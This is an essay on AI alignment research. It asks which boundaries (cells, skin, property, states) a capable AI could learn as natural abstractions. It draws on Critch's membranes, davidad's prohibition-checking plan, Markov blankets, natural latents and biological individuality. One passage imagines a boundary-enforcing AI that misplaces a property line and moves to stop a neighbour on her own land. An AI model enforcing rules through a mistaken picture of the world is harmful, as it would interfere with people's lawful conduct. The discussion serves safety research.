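# Which protected boundaries could be natural abstractions: bodies, minds, property, data, firms and states

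## Which boundaries AI safety proposals want protected

In AI safety research, a boundary is whatever separates a system from its surroundings and limits what passes between them. An animal's skin is a boundary, and on some accounts so are the fence around a house, the firewall of a computer network and the border of a state. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has argued that respect for boundaries could form a core of safe behaviour for very capable AI systems. They do not offer it as a full account of human values. An AI that never broke into anyone's body, mind or home might still have poor taste and no notion of a good life, but people would still be alive and able to object.

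Any such proposal needs a way for the AI to find the boundaries. The hope is that a capable learner studying cells, people and countries would divide them up much as humans do, without being given a list of boundaries. This is much more plausible for skin than for a national border, but the people who started the discussion mostly treated the two together.

### Critch's definition

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, defines a boundary as a membrane in a generalised sense: a layer of some stuff or other that separates a living system, physically or cognitively, from its environment. He adds that the layer "carves reality at the joints", an old philosophers' phrase for divisions that exist in the world before anybody describes it, and that its location is not entirely a matter of the living system's own judgement. He also warns that he does not just mean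 "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". He then gives six examples:

- a cell membrane, which separates the inside of a cell from the outside;
- a person's skin, which does the same for a body;
- a fence around a family's yard, between the place where the family lives and the neighbours;
- a digital firewall, between a local network and the rest of the internet;
- a lasting separation between two social groups;
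- a national border, between a state and its neighbours or international waters.

Critch prefers the broad term "living system" to "agent" because he wants to include a person acting without much purpose, or a country whose government is internally divided.

Critch's reason for wanting the concept comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory about which deal two parties will or should strike. The standard solutions need a disagreement point, the pair of payoffs (d₁, d₂) that the parties fall back on if talks fail. John Nash's solution selects the feasible deal (u₁, u₂) that maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). The theory treats d as fixed, but in real negotiations what one party does during the talks can change the other's fallback. Critch argues that d stays fixed only where something protects it, and that for many people in many situations the protected place is their home.

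To find out what protection exists before a negotiation starts, he proposes asking three questions in order. Is there a physical membrane around each party, and is it strong? If not, does a social convention protect the membrane? If not, would the parties have agreed from behind a veil of ignorance, before entering the negotiation, to respect each other's membranes? This scheme assumes that convention protects a membrane that already exists. That fits skin very well, since a norm against touching strangers protects a surface nobody had to invent, but it fits a border much less well, because convention often creates the border as well as protecting it.

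Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, shortened the definition to the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or an abstract space such as cyberspace, and kept all six examples. The shorter version makes the difficulty easier to see. A cell membrane has a causal basis, meaning that a physical difference at the boundary restricts what crosses it, whatever anyone believes. Any separation at an unfenced border across a plain depends on guards, maps and habits.

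### What davidad wants from boundaries

The most prominent use of boundaries was in a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) proposed dividing the work of a powerful AI into parts that people can inspect. AI services would help write a formal model of the world, which humans would review much as programmers review code. Other services would help people express, in the language of that model, what they want and what they want to rule out. A planner would search for a policy, and before anyone deployed it, a checking program would have to show that the policy stays within safety bounds, relative to the model. The plan aimed to get through the period of acute danger from AI and leave the harder questions about a good future for later.

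The checking program would check whether an AI keeps to a set of prohibitions. davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions) is that there is a set of prohibitions humans can understand, such that an AI that keeps to all of them will very probably not bring about an existential catastrophe, and that keeping to all of them is feasible using technology within the reach of science. Formally, each prohibition is a numerical feature of a possible course of events, equal to zero when there is no violation and negative otherwise. The hypothesis is that existential safety is highly probable if all the features are near zero, and that a policy can keep them there. davidad's analogy is that a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that nobody's ears are at risk if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

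Boundaries are davidad's candidate for the content of the prohibitions. He was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress towards formalising boundaries. He thought it plausible that there is some natural property Q that is implied by everything humanity would endorse after ideal reflection, and that itself implies that the AI does not kill everyone. Q leaves out a lot of ethics. A cancer grows inside the patient's own boundary, so davidad thought a rule of this kind would probably not let the AI ensure that nobody dies of cancer, although the AI could ensure that nobody dies from violence or pandemics.

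*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) is a published exchange between davidad and Chris Lakin, who was organising workshops on the subject. Lakin suggested that davidad meant the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), namely humans, but also to some degree those of plants and animals, and maybe those of nations, institutions and other things. davidad agreed, "to first order". He also agreed that finding and protecting the important boundaries would secure much of what safety should mean, and that some things, such as clean water and clean air, would need separate treatment. He wrote that his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

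Nations and institutions got only a "maybe" in that exchange, and neither man came back to it. A plan that dropped these doubtful cases and protected only bodies and minds could still let people die, because a person can die without anything piercing their skin. Under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a commenter asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources, without touching the person, would pierce the membrane. davidad replied "Almost surely not" and said the AI would therefore also need a handful of positive goals, such as providing water and sustenance. Another reply suggested extending the membrane to include property rights, which, unlike davidad's remedy, would require the AI to know who owns what.

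davidad has moved on since. In March 2024 he marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated and referred readers to his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and he now lists his post there as a former one. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026) describes his mounting hope of working with AI systems, some of which he considers aligned enough already. Still, anyone who wants an AI to keep out of places where it does not belong will need some account of where those places are.

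### What convergence would buy

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because the world itself supports it. The idea is associated with the researcher John Wentworth. Temperature is an example. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and nearly all the detail about them is useless for predicting what the gas will do to its surroundings. A learner that keeps only the temperature predicts well, whether it is a physicist, a neural network or an alien. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a great many of the concepts people use are like this.

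If boundaries are natural abstractions, safety engineers can tell an AI to respect them and expect it to interpret that roughly as they do, without having to write and update a list of every body and home. davidad also hoped that, if the relevant concepts are natural abstractions, the best formal statements of them could be very compact, which would make it easier for humans to understand what they were approving. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Critch makes it his goal to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane alone, without any theory of its preferences.

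Even if AI systems came to recognise the same boundaries as humans, they would not necessarily respect them. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that civilisations with no contact may each conclude by reflection that boundaries should be respected, but he strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. A reviewer of the essay found the central role of boundaries only "somewhat plausible" and said that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support it.

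It is also unclear how much davidad meant to rely on convergence. He accepted Lakin's suggestion that Markov blankets, a statistical device for separating an inside from an outside, are a natural abstraction for locating the important boundaries. But he told Lakin that he mainly intended for humans to help build the AI's inventory of what exists, perhaps with boundaries as a layer of interpretation on top. Wentworth listed as an open question how far boundaries exist by default in complex systems and how far training or selection has to produce them.

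### Physical barriers and legal lines

Critch's six examples seem to be different kinds of boundary. Membranes and skin keep things out by their chemistry and structure. A firewall blocks traffic, though an administrator chose which traffic. A fence will stop a toddler, but most adults could climb it and are kept out mainly by their understanding of what it stands for. A separation between social groups may consist only of people declining to deal with one another. Designing Buildings' *Boundaries to land and property*, a reference page for the construction trade, notes that the boundaries of nation states often appear only as lines on maps.

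The later examples are at least partly conventional boundaries, which hold because people expect one another to observe them and which could have been drawn elsewhere. They are still real and important, since a conscript who crosses the wrong one may be shot. But a learner could know everything about the soil and grass on both sides of a border without knowing that the border was there. Lakin compares the two kinds of boundary, writing that a bacterium survives only if its membrane is preserved and that a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades its borders. The comparison is fair as a description of what the two boundaries are for, but it doesn't explain how an outsider would find them. An outsider could see the membrane through a microscope, while finding the border usually involves reading treaties.

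An early comment on Critch's essay asked how his approach would tell when to disregard a "spurious" boundary. It gave most software patents as an example, and also national borders that do not match how people would prefer to group themselves. The objection is partly political, since people disagree about which borders are spurious. But this somewhat strengthens it. If even people with a shared history cannot agree on which boundaries deserve respect, physics is unlikely to settle the question for an AI.

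A commenter on the exchange between Lakin and davidad suggested that some boundaries, such as those that identify a human being, might have a single intuitive answer. The commenter added that property rights and the sovereignty of communities and municipalities have several possible boundaries, so somebody has to choose among them by preference. Culture, local law and custom initially constrain that choice, and they vary wildly. The commenter saw an advantage in admitting this, because developers could then build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. The commenter also guessed that boundaries which emerge without a choice might be enough for preserving life, but raised hard cases even there, asking when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary and how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it counts as a violation.

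### Type and placement

Suppose two families live next door to each other, with a fence between their gardens. One question is whether any capable learner would form the idea that people hold pieces of ground and that others should keep off them. This question is about the boundary type, meaning the general kind of boundary. A second question, about boundary placement, is whether such a learner would put the line between these two gardens where the families and the land registry put it.

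The fence between two gardens is weak evidence of where the property line is. The builder may have set it a metre inside the legal line to avoid a tree. If a storm blows the fence down, the property line stays where it was. If one family puts up a second fence to keep rabbits off the lettuces, they have a new barrier but no new property line. A learner that tracked only physical barriers would get all three cases wrong, even if it understood ownership in general.

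For skin, the two questions are nearly the same, because a learner that has the idea of a body and can see Alice knows roughly where Alice stops. But a learner that has the idea of ownership can't tell what Alice owns just by looking at her, and agreement about the type can hide disagreement about everything else. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) considers what very diverse civilisations would say about a moral question if all of them were trying to give the same answer, and argues that they would agree stealing is bad. A commenter objected that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would find the question unnatural and want to split it in two, expecting agreement that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Even if Critch is right, "stealing is bad" is an agreement about the type, and nobody can act on it without knowing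 what belongs to whom.

How much a misplaced boundary would matter depends on what the AI does about violations. davidad once described a "night-watchman" AI whose utility is the lowest score of any citizen. Each citizen's score counts how badly anyone violates their boundaries (zero for no violation, negative otherwise) and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. Suppose this AI understands property in general but puts the line between two neighbours' gardens a metre too far to one side. If one neighbour plants beans in the strip of her own garden that the AI assigns to the other, the AI would count this as a violation. In an otherwise peaceful and well-supplied world, that violation would set the AI's utility, giving it a reason to stop her.

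## How to tell whether a boundary is a natural abstraction

Most people would say that skin is a natural boundary and a property line isn't, but the cases in between need more exact tests. A leakage test measures how much passes between inside and outside without going through the boundary. A convergence test uses a theorem about when one learner's internal variables must contain another's. An erasure test is a thought experiment about what would remain if everybody forgot where the boundary is. The tests can conflict. For example, a property line can do well on leakage and convergence even though it would disappear if people forgot it.

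### Leakage

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. If V is the state of the inside, E the state of the outside and B the state of the blanket, the condition is

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) · P(E | B).

Somebody who knows the boundary B completely can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of shining a light in someone's eyes. The light acts on the eyes, which are part of the person's boundary, and affects the brain only through the signals the eyes send.

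Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapts the idea to living systems, which last through time and act on their surroundings. He divides the state of the whole world at each time step t into four parts:

- the viscera V, meaning the inside of the system;
- the active boundary A, the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, which one can interpret as actions;
- the passive boundary P, the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, which one can interpret as perceptions;
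- the environment E, meaning everything else.

He then measures leakage in each direction with conditional mutual information. I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. At each time step,

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

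Infiltration is how much knowing the environment's current state helps you predict the inside and its actions one step later, if you already know the current state of the inside and the boundary. Exfiltration is the same measure in the outward direction. Critch combines the values over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. A boundary is perfect if both are zero. No real boundary is perfect, so he calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

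These formulas don't refer to anyone's preferences or beliefs about the boundary. Critch thinks this makes respect for boundaries less arbitrary than most norms. He suspects there is a theorem to this effect, though he calls the idea speculation.

However, low leakage alone doesn't show that a boundary is a natural abstraction. Suppose that in a grid world, each cell's next state depends only on its own state, the states of the adjacent cells and some independent noise. Any closed loop two cells thick, with the inner layer as A and the outer layer as P, then has exactly zero infiltration and exfiltration, because no influence can travel two cells in one step. A loop around an arbitrary patch of lawn therefore has as little leakage as a loop around an animal.

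Critch also requires that the boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going. Formally, a decision rule takes in V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A, and the system survives for as long as the same rule predicts it well. This requirement does not clearly exclude the lawn, even though the lawn does nothing to maintain its edge, because the physics of the patch is also a rule that keeps predicting the patch, and Critch leaves open which rules count as decisions. Longer time steps help more, because if a step lasts a day, many things can cross the edge of the lawn within one step, while skin still keeps most of them out. Critch mentions that one could add a setting for the length of the steps and doubts that it is crucial, but it seems crucial for telling skin from lawn.

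Even with sensible time steps, the result of the leakage test depends on which histories it covers. In peaceful histories, a boundary that people respect looks much like a physical barrier. Suppose a farm's neighbours don't enter it uninvited in an ordinary year. Very little of what they do that year affects the crops except through dealings with the farmer, so infiltration is low. If the record also includes a famine in which the neighbours take potatoes at night, infiltration is higher.

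The method may also return several boundaries. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, a philosophy paper that uses Markov blankets to demarcate minds, concludes that a mind's boundary is nested, exists at multiple scales and sometimes includes objects in the environment. The researcher Abram Demski objected that a blanket made of fixed regions of space and time cannot follow a moving thing, such as a grasshopper that might hop either way. He later withdrew the objection. A commenter on the 2023 explainer argued that blankets need only statistical independence, so their variables could move with the animal, but had no full account of how.

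Leakage also does not always mean harm. Critch describes two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open up to exchange DNA. He counts this as a crossing, not a violation, because each opens in accordance with its own decision rule. The explainer instead defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

### Convergence

Natural abstraction is a claim about learners as well as the world, since Wentworth expects a wide range of cognitive architectures to converge on the same abstractions. One obstacle to proving this is that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which part of one model's structure must still have a counterpart in the other.

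They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements at two different places. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain the observations. Call Alice's latent Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

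- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable on its own determines Λ, so that H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once you know the bias, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict another. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can find the colour from any patch. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for chunks of the gas that are far apart. Each chunk has the same temperature, and once you know it, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in another.

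The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that mediates between the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell explain this as a flow of information. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must go through Bob's latent, and that includes Alice's latent.

In the exact case, Alice can compute her latent as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent can take only one value for each value of Bob's.

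Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can determine it from X₁ alone, and the same argument applies to X₂.

The result is robust to small errors. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch predicts that side almost perfectly, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

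The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so it cannot explain where the first boundaries come from. A natural latent also may not exist. And if Bob's latent is a complete recording of X₁, it contains Alice's variable, but Bob need not have a concept for that variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. They offer this as an intuition and not as part of the proof.

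### Erasure, and a field with sixteen possible lines

Suppose two farmers share a long field. A line divides the western farmer's part from the eastern farmer's, and it is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions. Someone who knows nothing else has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty about where the line is.

Now let X₁ be what the western farmer does over a season and X₂ what the eastern farmer does. One ploughs up to the line and turns round, and the other sows up to it from the far side. Anyone who watches either farmer for long enough can work out where the line is, so redundancy holds. If the other details of their work, such as when they stop for lunch, are unrelated, then mediation holds too, and the position of the line is an exact natural latent over their behaviour. Any observer who predicts both farmers and explains the connection between them must have that position somewhere in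 their model, even an alien who thinks only about where tractors turn.

If a wet spring keeps both farmers indoors, the line no longer explains everything they have in common. The theorem still applies to the line, because it only requires Alice's variable to be redundant and Bob's to mediate. So this invisible line does as well on convergence as temperature. The theorem applies whether a regularity comes from physics or from two people keeping an agreement.

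We can make that distinction with the erasure test, which is whether a learner would still find the boundary if all beliefs, records and habits concerning it were gone. Suppose everybody, including the farmers, forgets the line overnight, and the deeds, maps and plough marks vanish too, leaving only the terrain. If the terrain gives no evidence of where the line was, a learner has all 4 bits of uncertainty again and will guess right one time in sixteen, however intelligent it is.

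Now suppose that there is a river. With probability 0.9 it marks the line, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other 15 positions. The uncertainty after seeing the river is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 15) ≈ 0.14 + 0.72 = 0.86 bits.

The river supplies about 3.14 of the 4 bits. A learner that always guesses the river will be right nine times in ten, but it can't tell from the terrain which fields are the exceptions. If it enforces its guesses, it will side with the wrong farmer in some of them.

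This test measures how much a boundary's location depends on people continuing to treat it as a boundary. A hedge along a property line is an awkward case because it blocks sheep but also records where somebody once decided the line should go. Removing it would take away a real obstacle, but keeping it would leave evidence of that decision. A sensible rule is to keep anything that would still stop something from crossing and remove anything that only informs people. A learner could then find the hedge but could not know that it had ever been connected with ownership.

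Forgetting the line is also different from losing the idea of dividing land. The farmers still need to eat, and they may well divide the field again somewhere else. A reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the natural abstraction hypothesis, makes a similar point about units of length. The metre is not a natural abstraction, since other cultures used yards, cubits and stadia, and people would probably choose different units if cultural evolution ran again. But they would still have the concept of distance. The position of this line is like the metre, and having lines between fields might be like distance. Nobody can rerun history after the erasure to find out, so the evidence about boundary types has to come from animals, children and cultures that developed apart.

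The basis that remains after erasure can be causal or perceptual. A river too deep to wade gives a boundary a causal basis, as does the chemistry of a cell membrane. A boundary has a perceptual basis if cues lead observers of a given kind to see the same boundary without instruction. An ankle-deep stream stops nobody, but two new farmers with no history might both choose it as the obvious place to divide the land. Either kind of basis can coincide with a conventional boundary, as when a treaty adopts a deep river as a border.

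A perceptual basis is always relative to an observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, so only the first forms the abstraction "blue". If the soil changes from red to an equally bright grey halfway across a field, only the system with the colour camera can see the change.

### Agreement that comes from shared training

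Another possible test is to look inside AI systems and see whether they agree on a boundary. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similarity between the internal representations of powerful models than between those of weaker ones, but how to interpret this is in dispute. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Maria Brbic, who leads a machine-learning laboratory at the Swiss university, says that her team kept asking what the similarity scores meant. Property lines pose an additional problem, because models that learn from the same maps and legal records will agree about where a border is even if it is not a natural abstraction.

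In May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a way to separate the possible causes of agreement between learners, based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to swim fast and efficiently, but the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different. Similarly, learners may arrive at the same abstraction because they face similar data and similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they know. An exact description of an apple needs about 10²⁵ numbers, while treating it as an object with a position and a momentum needs a handful. On this view, convergence between similar learners is not automatically evidence that the abstraction is in the world.

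The essay illustrates this with aliens who land on Earth. Aliens who share only our physics should have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causal structure and approximate objects. Those who also live at roughly our scale and act in similar environments should have concepts of containers, tools, agents, boundaries and markets. To acquire the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises, they would probably have to study Earth or train on human data. So aliens need less in common with us to have the general idea of a boundary than to have the idea of a promise. They would need even more to know the line between the two farmers, because they would have to study these particular farmers.

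The essay also warns that agreement can be shallow. Image classifiers recognise apples about as well as people do, but a slight change designed to fool a classifier can make it confidently label an apple a toaster. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that also made sense to humans, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. If an AI's concept of ownership is as fragile as a standard classifier's concept of an apple, the AI could agree with its developers about every ordinary case but disagree when it searches hard for a plan that technically takes nothing from anyone.

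Several readers of the essay doubted that it had found a real alternative. One replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. If learners had to share more than that to converge, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Another pointed out that colours that form a tight cluster on one standard scale often don't on another, so natural clusters would require a naturally correct way of measuring similarity. A defender answered that the research uses information theory to avoid choosing a scale. Another commenter suggested that "good" might be convergent across human cultures but not for intelligent insects that live in colonies. The same could plausibly be true of "mine".

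Some mathematical work supports the idea that convergence depends on the kind of learner. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies simple world models with hidden states that take actions as input and produce observations as output. In general, two of these models can implement the same simple behaviour even if their structures do not map onto each other, even approximately. Under suitable restrictions, for instance if the hidden states form a vector space and change linearly, the smallest models of similar behaviours map onto a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. It is only partly known whether today's neural networks contain models of these restricted kinds.

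*Abstractions are not Natural* takes the sceptical case further, arguing that when systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because they are alike in their sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. Its best example is a game on a 6-by-6-pixel board, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels between black and white. System A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores for white pixels around the outer rim and black ones in the middle square. If both have to keep their programs short, A will probably develop the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and B will develop "rim" and "middle", even though they see the same board and have the same limits.

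A defender of the hypothesis replied that it concerns systems with general-purpose abilities, and that playing one small game doesn't require such abilities. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use concepts of both as they grew more capable. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general systems in the same environment failed to converge because their goals differed.

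In another reply, both systems play on the same board. System A then has to predict what B will do, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle" even though it scores no points for them. Whether "rim" is a natural abstraction therefore depends on whether nature includes the other player. I find this the most useful reply for thinking about boundaries, because the same is true of the field line.

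A property line between farmers' fields can't be found by examining the land alone, but any system that has to predict where the farmers will plough needs the line, whatever the system's goals are.

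## Organisms and bodies

If anything on Critch's list is a natural abstraction, it should be the membrane or the skin, because these boundaries don't depend on anyone recognizing them. A bacterium in a pond has a membrane even though nothing in the pond has a concept of membranes, whereas the line between the two farmers' fields exists because the farmers keep to it.

### What a living boundary does

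A cell membrane is a thin, oily layer that most dissolved substances cannot cross unaided. Salts, sugars and waste pass mainly through selective channels and pumps. Skin is a cruder barrier, but it keeps water in and most microbes out. A mammal keeps its internal temperature, acidity and salt balance within a narrow range, even when conditions outside vary widely. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma, in *Were You a Part of Your Mother?*, describes the protected region as a doughnut. Skin covers the outside and the gut lining covers the hole, so in this sense a pea in the stomach is still outside the body.

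Organisms also keep rebuilding their boundaries, unlike the arbitrary patch of lawn that did well on leakage. Skin cells die and flake off, others divide to replace them, and a small cut closes within days. *Forms of life*, an essay on biological individuality, quotes a definition of the organism as a system of diverse parts that together maintain its structure "despite turnover of material".

Damage to the boundary also predicts what happens inside. A cell with a large hole in its membrane loses its contents and dies. Someone with burns over most of their skin may die from fluid loss or infection, even if the fire never reached the heart or brain. So keeping track of a body's skin helps any learner predict whether the body will be alive next week.

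### Finding individuals by how well they predict themselves

A search for membranes would miss living things that don't have a single neat one. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a method that visitors to another planet could use with little prior knowledge of the life there. They propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their own past into their own future. We can predict a lot about a dog's state tomorrow from its state today, but very little about what will be in a cubic metre of space tomorrow from the wind there today.

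Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate system at time n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Together they provide I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ, Eₙ) bits of information about the system's next state. System and environment often hold some of the same information, so there is more than one way to divide the credit. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- organismal individuality, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ), which is how well the system predicts itself, and which credits the system with anything it shares with the environment;
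- colonial individuality, A = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ), which is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment;
- environmental determination, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ), which is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Environmental determination is nearly the same as Critch's infiltration, except that it has no separate boundary layer.

The differences are easiest to see if system and environment hold one bit each. These cases are extreme versions of a two-unit model that Krakauer and colleagues work through:

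| What happens at each step | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps its own bit; the environment's bit is random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The system copies the environment's random bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The system flips its bit if the environment's random bit is 1, and otherwise keeps it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| System and environment always hold the same, unchanging bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A system that copies its environment is like a vortex in a fluid, kept going by a temperature difference. The flipping system is colonial because its past matters only in combination with its surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues have in mind microbes that store little information about their environment and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with it. A system in which both bits are always the same is like a well-adapted organism, which already contains much of the information it could get from its environment.

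That last case is ambiguous, because the record would look the same if the system were copying the environment at every step. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves more generally that two cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. He distinguishes individuals by disturbing something and seeing where the disturbance goes. Two exact copies of a pattern can't be told apart by their contents, but a change to one need not affect the other. Human bodies are easy to separate this way. If you prick Alice's finger, her heart rate changes, but Bob's doesn't if he is out of earshot.

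The theory is less good at finding the edge of an individual. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither A* nor A ever falls as the system grows, so we can't find a dog's boundary by starting with a rough guess, adding nearby things one at a time, and stopping when the score falls. The dog and its kennel together score at least as high as the dog alone, and the whole universe scores highest. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary would require an added penalty for size, which they do not supply.

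Including a new piece in the system can raise or lower environmental determination, because it removes the piece's influence on the system but adds any outside influence on the piece. If the guessed boundary leaves out one of the dog's legs, including the leg should remove a lot of influence, through blood and nerves, and add little. Including the kennel should reduce environmental determination much less. This favours a boundary near the skin, but environmental determination is also zero for the whole universe, so the method still needs a penalty for size.

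Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, tested one such penalty for size. They ran 10,000 simulations of evolving species at each of several mutation rates and computed the organismal score for groups of species, adjusted for group size. At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species scored highest. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species did, and above about 0.05 no stable population lasted. So even with the penalty, the highest-scoring unit depended on the mutation rate.

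Krakauer and colleagues expect individuals to be nested, as cells are within bodies and bodies within populations. This complicates a safety proposal, because a learner using their theory would probably identify Alice as an individual, but it would also identify her liver cells and perhaps her village. It would need some further reason to protect Alice in particular.

### Colonies, clones and partners

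Biologists and philosophers have several criteria for what belongs to a single organism. On the physiological criterion, the parts of an organism work together to keep it alive. *Do concepts of individuality account for individuation practices* describes the philosopher Thomas Pradeu's immune criterion, on which anything an organism's immune system rejects is not part of that organism. On the evolutionary criterion, an individual is something that natural selection can act on, so individuals must vary, inherit traits and differ in how well they reproduce. These criteria agree fairly well for an adult dog but can conflict in other cases.

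The Portuguese man-o-war is a siphonophore, a relative of the jellyfish. It looks like one animal, but Kingma notes that one could equally view it as a stable and highly organised community. Its units bud from a single fertilised egg and specialise in floating, catching prey, digesting or reproducing. Physiologically they are one organism, and selection acts largely on the whole, since most units can't reproduce alone. Because the units share an origin, there is also no obvious reason for immune rejection between them. There is little doubt about where the man-o-war's outer edge lies, but it is unclear whether there are further individuals inside it.

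An aspen grove may be a clone, with many trunks growing from one root system that began as a single seed. If a road cuts the roots, there are two physiological units but still only one set of genes. Evolutionary criteria could favour the whole clone, because it came from one seed, or the separate trunks, because they can survive and spread at different rates. The immune criterion helps little, because plants have no circulating immune cells. Shared genes don't settle the matter either, since *Community First Theory*, a study of genetically uniform populations of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, places them somewhere between a society and an organism. As with the man-o-war, aspens are clearly living things with boundaries, but it is unclear whether the boundary goes round each trunk or the whole grove.

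A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga or photosynthetic bacterium. You can often trace its outer edge on a rock, but it isn't clear whether that edge surrounds an organism or a very small ecosystem. Physiologically the partners form a unit, but in many lichens the fungus spreads by spores that carry no alga, so on the evolutionary criterion there are at least two lineages. Neither partner has an immune system like an animal's.

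Humans also have microbial partners. Krakauer and colleagues cite estimates of 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes in one person. *A pluralistic view of holobionts in the context of process ontology* sets out the physiological case for counting a host and its microbes as one organism: the microbes help to build and maintain the body, they live in it, and the immune system tolerates them. The evolutionary case is weaker. *“Microbiota, symbiosis and individuality summer school” meeting report* describes a debate over whether hosts and microbes vary, inherit and reproduce together as a unit, which they often do not. Where the boundary lies has practical consequences, because if gut bacteria are part of the patient, a course of antibiotics destroys part of the patient.

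A transplanted kidney raises a similar question. It cleans the patient's blood, so physiologically it is part of the patient, but it carries someone else's genes and will not pass them on to the patient's children. As *Placental Immune Tolerance and Organ Transplantation* explains, the immune system will usually attack the kidney unless doctors prevent it. On a strict immune criterion, the kidney might become part of the patient when the drugs work and stop being part when they fail. *How many ways can you die?* accepts such shifts, giving the example of a nerve cell that the immune system tolerates one day and rejects a few months later. That may be a reasonable way to do immunology, but a guardian AI that used this criterion would treat a kidney under immune attack as outside the body it was meant to protect. Again, only the location of the boundary is in doubt, since everybody agrees that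 the patient has a body.

### Pregnancy

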